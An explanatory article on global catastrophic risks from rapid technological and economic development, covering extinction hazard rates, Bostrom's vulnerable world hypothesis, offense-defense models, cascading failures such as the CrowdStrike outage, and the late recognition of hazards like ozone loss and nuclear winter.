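# Global catastrophic risks from fast economic and technological development, including artificial intelligence

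## What the class of risk is and how it came to be named

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, such as the death of hundreds of millions of people or the collapse of civilisation. An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Both terms are now used in American policy. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and RAND (2024) wrote an assessment to meet the Act's requirements. It covers artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

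Risks from rapid development are the anthropogenic risks that new technology and economic growth create, including any that nobody has recognised yet. Anthropogenic risks are those that human activity causes, such as nuclear war, as opposed to natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Many anthropogenic risks exist only because somebody invented something, or because the world became rich enough to do an old thing on a vast scale. A hazard is whatever could cause the catastrophe, whether a technology, a substance, a practice, or dependence on a system that could fail.

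The definition of existential risk covers both human extinction and the loss of humanity's prospects. The second part is contentious because, while extinction is a question of fact, judging whether humanity's prospects are gone depends on what a good future would contain. Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. They would separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. The best-founded estimates in the field avoid this problem because they cover only extinction.

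### The hazard rate and the natural baseline

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. Over a thousand years, the risk is about 63%. With a constant hazard rate μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and a rate that never falls, however small, adds up without limit.

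Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. There are no past extinctions of *Homo sapiens* to count, and a list of known natural dangers might be incomplete, so they asked which extinction rates would make such long survival improbable. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. At an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is only about 10%, and higher rates make it smaller. They conclude that the natural rate is likely to be below 1 in 870,000 a year. By the same standard, the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a limit of 1 in 87,000. Excluding only rates that would give *Homo sapiens* a one-in-a-million chance or less of surviving that long raises the limit to 1 in 14,000.

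The method's great advantage is that it covers natural dangers nobody has identified. However, only survivors can apply it. A species that can date its own fossils must have lasted long enough to learn how, so its record might look reassuring even if the danger had been high. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this bias. If extinction rates had been very high, the survivors would mostly be those who developed science unusually early, and they would look back on a short record. In the simplest model, the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, which they find implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

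The figure of 1 in 870,000 is still the least secure of the three, because it is based on the survival of a genus, and several species in that genus, including Neanderthals, died out. The highest fossil estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is slightly higher than 1 in 870,000. All the mammal estimates are far below 1 in 14,000.

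New technologies have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without a catastrophe, which by the 10% standard rules out only hazard rates above about 2.8% a year. A rate of 2.8% would make a catastrophe within a century about 94% likely, so the record rules out almost none of the rates of interest. For a machine or an organism that laboratories have yet to build, t is zero and the formula gives no upper bound. A low natural rate does not by itself show that the technological rate is high. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors conclude that anthropogenic extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they concede that this part of the comparison relies far more on speculation.

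### From a list of dangers to a class with unknown members

An early statement that many such risks are still unrecognised comes from a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose grant-making project later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed seven dangers that could reverse, halt or substantially slow the rise in living standards:

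- wars, terrorist acts and accidents that more powerful technology makes worse, particularly nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI
- a natural pandemic
- climate change
- a failure to keep innovating
- scarcity of a key resource, such as oil
- an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
- an oppressive government with power over much of the world

His threshold is lower than hundreds of millions of deaths, since a long stagnation would meet it. He added that there are probably many such risks that "essentially no one today is aware of". He gave no argument for this claim, which is almost an aside in a post that mainly defends economic development.

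The next year, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford made a case for treating the risks together in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by seven researchers. It covers four technologies: synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological systems), geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate), distributed manufacturing (production without central factories, of which 3D printing is an early form) and artificial general intelligence (AI that could think and plan across all the domains that humans can). These have little in common technically, but the Institute gives a practical reason for addressing "the class of unprecedented risks as a whole". Governments can assess the four in similar ways, and the sensible responses are often the same, such as paying scientists to report on dangers in their own fields or letting them raise safety concerns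 anonymously. Many of the dangers were also too uncertain or distant for policies aimed at particular outcomes. The brief adds that markets undersupply protection against all of them.

That reasoning supports a common policy but does not establish a common cause, and the brief covers only named risks. The Global Challenges Foundation, which campaigns for stronger global governance, also included unidentified risks in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, a report co-written by Dennis Pamlin that it published in February 2015. The report uses "infinite impact" to mean the end of human life or a collapse into great suffering without recovery, which is close to the meaning of existential risk. Its executive summary, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, traces most of the twelve to the growth of knowledge and to economic and technical development, and lists "unknown consequences" as the last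 of the emerging risks.

The category covers all the dangers that each look extremely unlikely but might together make up a noticeable share of the total risk. According to Vice, the examples in the full report include a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, a video game too addictive to pause, animals that experimenters have made more intelligent than humans, and deadly aliens. The category's name does not quite fit these examples, since all of them can be imagined and aliens have nothing to do with economic growth. The summary also suggests a way to estimate the total risk without listing each danger. If intelligent life usually destroys itself before it spreads through the galaxy, that would explain why astronomers see no sign of it, and would imply a high overall risk from known and unknown sources. The lack of signs has other possible explanations, however, so it is weak evidence of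 high risk.

Tzezana argued in *Unknown risks* (2018) that rapid economic, scientific and technological change brings unforeseen risks, so many future global catastrophic risks are probably unknown at present. The fuller text, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018*, gives two historical examples. In 1900 very few people could have predicted that atomic energy would become a main potential cause of catastrophe, and in 1945, when governments founded the United Nations, climate change was very far from public attention. These two cases, both chosen with hindsight, make further surprises likely but do not indicate how many there will be or how bad. They also differ, because a danger can be far from public attention while a few scientists already understand it.

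The idea reached the United Nations through its Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which oversees the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) concentrates on biotechnology and AI. Its central claim is that the risks of emerging technologies were often small compared with their benefits in the past, but no longer are. UNDRR places both technological hazards and existential risk within the scope of the Framework. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit that had already campaigned for more attention to the subject, wrote the study at UNDRR's request, so the study resulted partly from advocacy as well as from official demand.

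*Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024), published by the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA) a year after the Oxford brief, traces today's overlapping crises to the acceleration of social and economic development since the middle of the twentieth century. The Oxford brief had not named a common cause.

Not every list still includes the open category. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers five named risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. Garcia (2025), who wrote the AI chapter, discusses systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. She is most concerned about AI in nuclear command, where false alarms and shorter decision times could lead to an unintended war. The 2018 edition also discussed highly capable AI whose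 goals conflict with human ones. The Foundation presents the 2026 list as five of the biggest risks, so the omission does not imply that the other dangers have gone away.

### What the members share

The Future of Humanity Institute lists five features of unprecedented technological risks. One is their scale, which asteroid risks share. Another is that the new technologies may be much harder to control than nuclear weapons. A risk cannot need this second feature to belong to the class, because the Institute's first example is nuclear weapons.

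There are no historical frequencies for global catastrophes, so any probability assigned to them involves some speculation. Societies also cannot learn to prevent them by trial and error, as they do with aircraft, where investigators study one crash to prevent the next, because after a global catastrophe there may be nobody left to use the lesson. The technology may also arrive suddenly. The bombing of Hiroshima came six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt, and the first atomic bombs were about a thousand times as powerful as earlier weapons.

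Nuclear war had all three features in 1945 but fits them less well now. Governments have had decades to study the weapons and near misses to learn from. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket off Norway, operators suspected a nuclear missile, and President Yeltsin reportedly had to decide whether to retaliate. Officials can examine such an episode afterwards, though they still cannot rehearse a nuclear war. The three features describe a hazard when it is new. Nuclear war remains in the class because it originated in a new technology.

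Climate change also qualifies by origin, since it is a product of industrial growth. There is only one atmosphere to learn from, but warming builds up over decades, so scientists can measure it and governments can correct their policies along the way, a limited form of trial and error. Warming would be sudden only if it crossed some threshold, for example one that triggered a large release of methane from permafrost.

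A natural pandemic that spreads by air travel is harder to classify. The Global Challenges Foundation listed pandemics among the products of economic and technological development in 2015 and among natural catastrophes in 2018. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat this as a boundary case and compare the present risk with the natural baseline. If modern conditions multiply a natural risk by k, they account for (k − 1)/k of the resulting risk, which is half when k is 2 and 93% when k is 14. A claim that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year implies that k is at least 14, or at least 870 on the tightest bound on the natural baseline. Only the added risk belongs to the risks from rapid development. Air travel raises k, but medicine and disease surveillance lower it, so there may be no added risk.

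### Karnofsky's counterweight

Karnofsky thought that development mostly reduces the danger from natural pandemics, and also from asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar flares, which richer societies can better predict, prevent or survive. He found that it both raises and lowers the risks from weapons, climate change, resource scarcity and oppressive government. Growth raises carbon dioxide emissions, for instance, but it also brings better energy technology and makes people feel able to pay for it. The remaining risk on his list, a failure to keep innovating, comes from too little development.

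He also considered the benefits, which he called "global upside possibilities". They include a massive reduction in poverty, wiser decisions across society, and space settlements that would limit the damage of any one catastrophe. He thought a world that had achieved these things would be much less vulnerable than the present one. He also thought the listed dangers were quite unlikely to cause complete extinction in the next hundred years or so, partly because many people live in remote places and many governments probably have protected refuges. If he somehow knew that development was equally likely to end in extinction or in a brighter long-term future, he could easily imagine preferring it to stagnation.

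That preference depends on how good the bright future would be compared with how bad extinction would be. Karnofsky declined to quantify this, and someone who weighed the two differently could reject his preference without disputing any of his facts. His accounting also works best for dangers that are already recognised. Wealth and scientific capacity might well help against an unrecognised hazard, but nobody can yet compare that help with development's contribution to the hazard. He left the overall balance, including risks that were not yet salient, to a later post.

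## How economic growth and invention create new hazards

Economic growth and invention create hazards in at least five ways: weapons become more destructive, more people gain access to dangerous tools, small harms add up as output grows, failures spread through connected systems, and technologies combine in dangerous ways. One hazard can involve several of these. For instance, an engineered pathogen might be deadlier than any natural disease and accessible to far more people than a nuclear weapon is.

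### Greater destructive power

The first atomic bombs were a thousandfold advance in explosive power, and hydrogen bombs were up to a thousand times more powerful still, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The second step took less than a decade. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT, or about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). By 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

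More powerful weapons reduce the number of people who must cooperate to cause a catastrophe. Killing hundreds of millions of people with rifles and conventional bombs would take large armies many years, and thousands of officers would have chances to refuse or give up. A few leaders and missile crews could do it with nuclear weapons in a day.

Energy release overstates the increase in damage, however. The area that a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy, so a bomb that releases a thousand times as much energy destroys about a hundred times the area. Greater destructive power also does not mean more frequent use or wider access. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom knows of no evidence that any other group has ever had one. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,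 which are difficult and expensive to make.

### Wider access

More people can get dangerous technology as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, and AI may speed up both. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) estimates from the US wealth distribution that halving a tool's price roughly triples the number of people who can buy it. The Future of Humanity Institute expects engineered viruses to need much less knowledge and equipment than nuclear weapons, and thinks a single undetected terrorist group could plausibly make and release them once the technology exists.

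The effect of wider access is easy to calculate if every actor is equally dangerous. Suppose each of N actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently. The chance that one particular actor causes none is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, the results are:

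| Actors with access (N) | Average number of catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Individual actors in the bottom row are no more dangerous than those in the top row. While N is small, the risk rises almost in proportion to it. A million actors would cause an average of one catastrophe a year, but because some years would have two or more and others none, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%.

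The independence assumption can fail in two ways. First, actors may share a cause of danger, such as a war, an ideology or a published recipe. Suppose a recipe has even odds of working, and each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is two in a million if it works and zero if it fails. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among a million actors is 43%, compared with 63% if they were independent. If the recipe works, the chance is 86%. Second, actors may imitate each other. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would make further attacks more likely everywhere, because everyone would then see it as something a person could do. Imitation doesn't change the chance of the first attack, but it raises the number that follow.

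Nobody has measured p. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. His figure is a share of the population, whereas p is an annual chance of success, which also depends on skill, money and luck. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but neither caused a global catastrophe. The average p can also change as access widens, because laboratories can screen their staff while a technique still requires specialists, but nobody screens the general public.

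### Small harms that add up

Some hazards can arise without any dangerous actor. A single tonne of carbon dioxide has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the world will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, according to a Global Carbon Project estimate reported in ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). The Project, an international group of more than 140 researchers, calculates that the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes if it is to limit long-term warming to 1.5°C. Emissions at the 2026 rate would reach that limit in about three and a half years.

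Total emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If output grows by 3% a year, emissions per unit must fall by about 2.9% a year to keep the total constant. Growth can therefore make a harmless practice dangerous without any new invention. Many small releases of chlorofluorocarbons, which were used as refrigerants and spray-can gases, together thinned the ozone layer.

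The combined effect of emissions can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Land and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but warming weakens this absorption. The Global Carbon Project attributes 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960 to that weakening, according to Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025).

Economies can grow without increasing this kind of harm if cleaner technology cuts emissions per unit of output faster than output rises. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré told Technology Networks that 35 countries had cut their emissions while their economies grew, twice as many as a decade earlier. The world as a whole has not yet done this. Fossil fuel emissions are on course to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but researchers attribute this mainly to lower oil use, probably because of the Iran war. Total emissions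 are still rising because of changes in land use, including fires on drained peatland.

### Failures that spread

On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million devices running Microsoft Windows. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). According to Microsoft, the damage was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers ran many critical services (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*). The Internet Worm of 1988, a self-copying program, disabled up to 10% of connected computers (Muffett, *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*), but these were only about 6,000 machines, and much less depended on them at the time.

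*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 American hospitals during the outage, based on monitoring of hospitals' internet connections. It counts nearly 1,100 disrupted services, of which 58.5% were non-clinical or impossible to classify. The method detects which services went offline but does not measure harm to patients.

Shared systems can make simultaneous failures much more likely without making individual failures more likely. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1% chance of a computer failure on a given day. If their systems are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they all depend on one component that has a 1% chance of failing, that chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the shared component makes it far more likely that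 patients will have no working hospital nearby.

The original shock can also be natural. Economic growth has put critical infrastructure near active volcanoes. A chapter that Beard and Hobson (2024) summarise in *An Anthology of Global Risk* maps active volcanoes alongside places where manufacturing or transport has few alternatives, and identifies locations where even a fairly small eruption could do worldwide harm.

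Known computer failures have fallen far short of a global catastrophe, partly because people could repair the systems. CrowdStrike quickly found the defect and issued a correction. Differences between systems also limited the damage, because the faulty update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, according to CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners*. In 2017, the WannaCry attack locked computers in Britain's National Health Service, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found no reported increase in deaths, although the researchers call mortality a crude measure of harm to patients. A longer failure that also disabled repair tools could be much worse, but these cases provide little evidence about how likely such a failure is.

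### Combinations of technologies

The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. With n technologies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of technologies roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Going from 10 technologies to 20 increases the number of pairs from 45 to 190. The number of groups of three grows faster, from 120 to 1,140.

Combining things that are harmless separately can create a danger. The Future of Humanity Institute gives the example of a disease with high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period. Each property occurs in nature, but a disease with all three would cause a global catastrophe. Natural selection tends to limit how destructive pathogens become, but synthetic biology could remove that limit. Technologies can also speed up each other's development. Shovelain and Turchin mention DNA origami, a use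 of biotechnology that folds DNA into tiny structures and so helps engineers who work at the molecular scale.

Most pairs of technologies are harmless or useless. If 1% were dangerous, the 190 pairs among 20 technologies would include about two dangerous ones. Nobody knows the real percentage, so counting pairs doesn't provide an estimate of the risk, but it does show why it is hard to check every combination in advance. Some combinations reduce danger. Nuclear missiles on submarines gave each superpower a force that its opponent could not expect to destroy in a surprise attack, which made striking first less attractive.

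### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn no black balls so far, but it cannot put any ball back. The urn illustrates transition risk, which comes from developing something new. A black ball could also create a state risk, which lasts as long as the technology does.

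Bostrom's main thought experiment starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and someone else would eventually have discovered it. Banning the materials would have required the government to confiscate glass and batteries everywhere. Anyone with a grievance could have bombed a city. Bostrom considers it lucky that real nuclear bombs need rare materials, because people did not know this before they studied nuclear physics.

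He states the vulnerable world hypothesis as follows: if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone opposes.
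- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is higher than hundreds of millions of deaths but does not require extinction. The hypothesis also allows that a world could survive a black ball if it left the default condition, and Bostrom's proposed remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, are ways to leave it.

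Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilisation. The amount of harm per attack matters as much as ease of use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. If each of a million actors had a one-in-a-million chance of success each year, there would be one success a year on average. At that rate, destroying hundreds of cities with nuclear bombs would take centuries, but a single pathogen could kill billions.

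A Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilisation and a reason to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's submarines, one nuclear explosion could destroy other weapons over a wide area, and nobody could detect a missile launch. Whichever side struck first would survive almost unharmed, or might at least believe it would. Each government would then have reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. This type of vulnerability can arise even if only a few states have such weapons.

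In what Nick Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, or "worse global warming", a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. His example is a world where the climate is several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases as ours, so that emissions cause 15°C or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. He suggests that a gain of less than 1% of annual income might persuade half the world's people to take this kind of harmful action.

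A Type-0 vulnerability comes from a hidden danger in a technology that people would choose to use even if they coordinated well. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. But scientists made a serious error in predicting the yield of a later nuclear test, Castle Bravo. They expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If the atmosphere had been flammable and a similar error in the earlier calculations had hidden this, the first test would have ended life on Earth.

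Bostrom does not treat that scenario as a pure Type-0 case, because fear of a German bomb might have led the scientists to accept a known risk. He gives a clearer example in "surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but he notes that their analysis could contain a hidden flaw.

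The typology fits three of the five mechanisms well. Type-1 combines destructive power with wide access, Type-2a requires only destructive power, and Type-2b describes harms that add up. Failures that spread through shared systems fit less easily. They resemble Type-0 accidents, but people create them by gradually coming to rely on the same systems, so no single invention has to be the black ball. Shovelain and Turchin cite Manheim's similar suggestion that an accumulation of grey balls could also cause an existential catastrophe.

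Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His examples show that a black ball is conceivable, but not that one exists. He also attributes humanity's record to luck, but if the urn contains no black balls, luck was not needed to avoid drawing one. A ball's colour can also change, because an invention that is devastating in one decade could be manageable in the next, once an affordable defence exists. Bostrom allows for this by saying that vulnerabilities can open and close.

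### Shovelain and Turchin's dangerous decade

The urn analogy doesn't cover how soon a catastrophe might happen. Shovelain and Turchin try to estimate this with a model in which the number of dangerous actors keeps multiplying. They begin with the simpler case of a fixed number n of groups, each with probability p of causing a catastrophe in a year. Over T years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT). With 100 groups and p at 1 in 100,000, it reaches 95% after 3,000 years.

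They then assume that the number of actors doubles every two years as equipment gets cheaper. With the same p and one actor at the start, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 1.4% after ten years and 98.7% after twenty. Almost all the risk falls within what they call a "dangerous decade", which they thought could begin as early as the 2020s. Starting conditions matter little. If p is ten times smaller, the dangerous period arrives only about five years later, because growth in the number of actors soon offsets the lower p.

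In another version, each actor also becomes more dangerous over time, and the chance of catastrophe rises from low to almost certain within about two years. This version is much less reliable. One of its formulas allows a probability above 1, and the draft still contains its authors' questions about how to fix it.

Even the simpler version has two mathematical errors. Its growth formula multiplies the number of actors by 2.7 every two years, although the text says the number doubles. The formula also treats the final number of actors as if they had all been present from the beginning. With both errors corrected, the rise from 1.4% to 98.7% takes between 16 and 17 years, which is still short compared with the time governments often need to agree on a treaty.

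The model's assumptions about the world are more doubtful. It gives every actor the same p and treats them as independent, although shared causes and imitation could change the result. The result also depends on the number of actors continuing to double. Twenty doublings turn one actor into about a million, but growth must eventually stop because the number of people is finite, and it could stop much earlier if a skill remains hard to learn. Shovelain and Turchin support the trend partly by citing the falling price of reading DNA, but reading DNA is much easier than designing, producing and effectively releasing a pathogen.

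A smaller catastrophe could halt technological progress before anyone became able to cause a larger one. This would prevent extinction, but the smaller catastrophe might itself kill hundreds of millions of people. If the number of actors grew very quickly, many smaller catastrophes could also happen at once and add up to a global one.

### Whether defences keep pace

Growth pays for vaccines, policing and better software as well as weapons, but Shovelain and Turchin's model has no term for improving defences. To add one, suppose the number of actors grows at a rate k and better defences reduce each actor's chance of success at a rate d. If the hazard rate starts at h, it is he^((k − d)t) after t years. If d is smaller than k, the hazard rate keeps rising, and if they are equal, it stays constant. A catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases. If d is larger than k, the hazard rate falls,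 and the cumulative risk over all time is only h/(d − k). For example, if h is 0.1% a year and d exceeds k by 0.05, the cumulative risk is 0.02, which means about a 2% chance that a catastrophe ever happens. But if the number of actors doubles every two years, the hazard rate falls only if defences more than halve each actor's chance of success every two years.

Computer viruses show that rapid growth in threats does not always end in collapse. Shovelain and Turchin cite them as a precedent for fast-growing danger, with about a million new malicious programs appearing each day in the 2010s. The internet kept working because users and companies improved their defences and repaired the damage. Pathogens are harder to contain this way because people cannot be restored from a backup as computers can.

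*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of its models concerns zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about and the software's developers do not. In a system with N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which on average number A(N − D)/N. If both sides put in equal effort, increasing it helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With ten flaws, for example, the attacker has on average 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten.

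Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern. A small attacking army can concentrate at one point, while the defender has to spread out along the whole front. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every point strongly, concentration no longer helps. They mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost. If France and Germany had both had twice the resources in 1940, France might have closed the gap.

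This pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold. First, full protection at any one point defeats an attack there. Second, a defender who invests enough can fully protect every point. Third, until the defender has done so, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but does real damage if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors would interfere with each other before they could form a complete barrier. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of success, and every missile that gets through hits its target. Ten missiles would produce one hit on average, and a thousand would produce 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this reasoning to attacks on a warship. If it also applies to nuclear missiles, a country would suffer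 more hits as arsenals grew, even if it added an interceptor for each new missile.

They left pathogens and terrorism to future work, which is unfortunate because wider access matters most there. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for vaccines that each target one pathogen, since designers could keep making new pathogens. It is more likely to hold for broader protection, such as general-purpose vaccines and early detection of outbreaks. Even strong protection might not be enough when a single successful attack can cause a catastrophe. If a million actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of success a year and defences stop 99% of otherwise successful attacks, the annual risk falls from 63% to 1%, but the risk over a century is still 63%.

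The models also assume that defenders invest in step with attackers. With a new technology, defenders may not yet know what to protect, and both sides start with little investment, a level at which growth favours the attacker. A new invention can also make new kinds of attack possible, as computers did with cyberattacks. An invention may therefore be seriously dangerous in its first years even if good defences are likely in the long run.

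A shift towards defence could make matters worse before it makes them better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and any wars are large too. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. The model's conclusion would not carry over to Bostrom's safe first strike, where a quick war could still devastate civilisation.

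All these models of offence and defence require an attacker, but greenhouse gas emissions and the CrowdStrike failure had none. Protection against emissions depends on whether cleaner production spreads faster than output grows, and protection against failures like CrowdStrike's depends on whether backup systems spread faster than dependence on shared systems.

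## Why new hazards are recognised late and hard to estimate

People don't build defences against a danger they haven't noticed. The recognition lag is the time from when a hazard is introduced to the first credible warning about it. It is negative if the warning comes first.

| Hazard | Introduced | First credible warning | Recognition lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | About 1930 | 1974 | About 44 years | Discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
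| Nuclear winter | 1945 | 1983 | 38 years | Scientists still dispute its severity |
| Ignition of the atmosphere by a nuclear bomb | 1945 | 1942 | −3 years | Calculations indicated that it could not happen |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Not yet possible | 2024 | Negative, probably by a decade or more | Scientists called for nobody to make them |

### Two late warnings

CFCs were introduced as a safer alternative to poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who led their development, demonstrated that they were neither toxic nor flammable by inhaling one and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades in the air and drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in *Nature* that ultraviolet light there splits a chlorine atom from a CFC molecule. The chlorine takes an oxygen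 atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. It can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1974 Molina and Rowland correctly warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they did not foresee that the worst loss would be over Antarctica. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone there had fallen by about a third. Chemists traced this loss to reactions on polar ice clouds, which the 1974 theory did not include. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. Paul Newman and colleagues later simulated what would have happened if CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

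The blast and heat of nuclear weapons were obvious from the start, but their effect on the climate was not. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning forests and cities could block sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that a large nuclear war could cool inland regions to between −15°C and −25°C, and called this nuclear winter. The arsenals of 1945 were far too small to have this effect, so the delay in recognising it is better counted from the mid-1950s, which makes it a little under 30 years rather than 38. Later models gave a wide range of results, partly because nobody knows how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

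### The Los Alamos calculation

Scientists rarely examine a danger before they can create it, but they did so after Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in Los Alamos report LA-602. The report is dated 1946, a year after the first test, but Hans Bethe and other physicists had already dismissed the danger on similar grounds.

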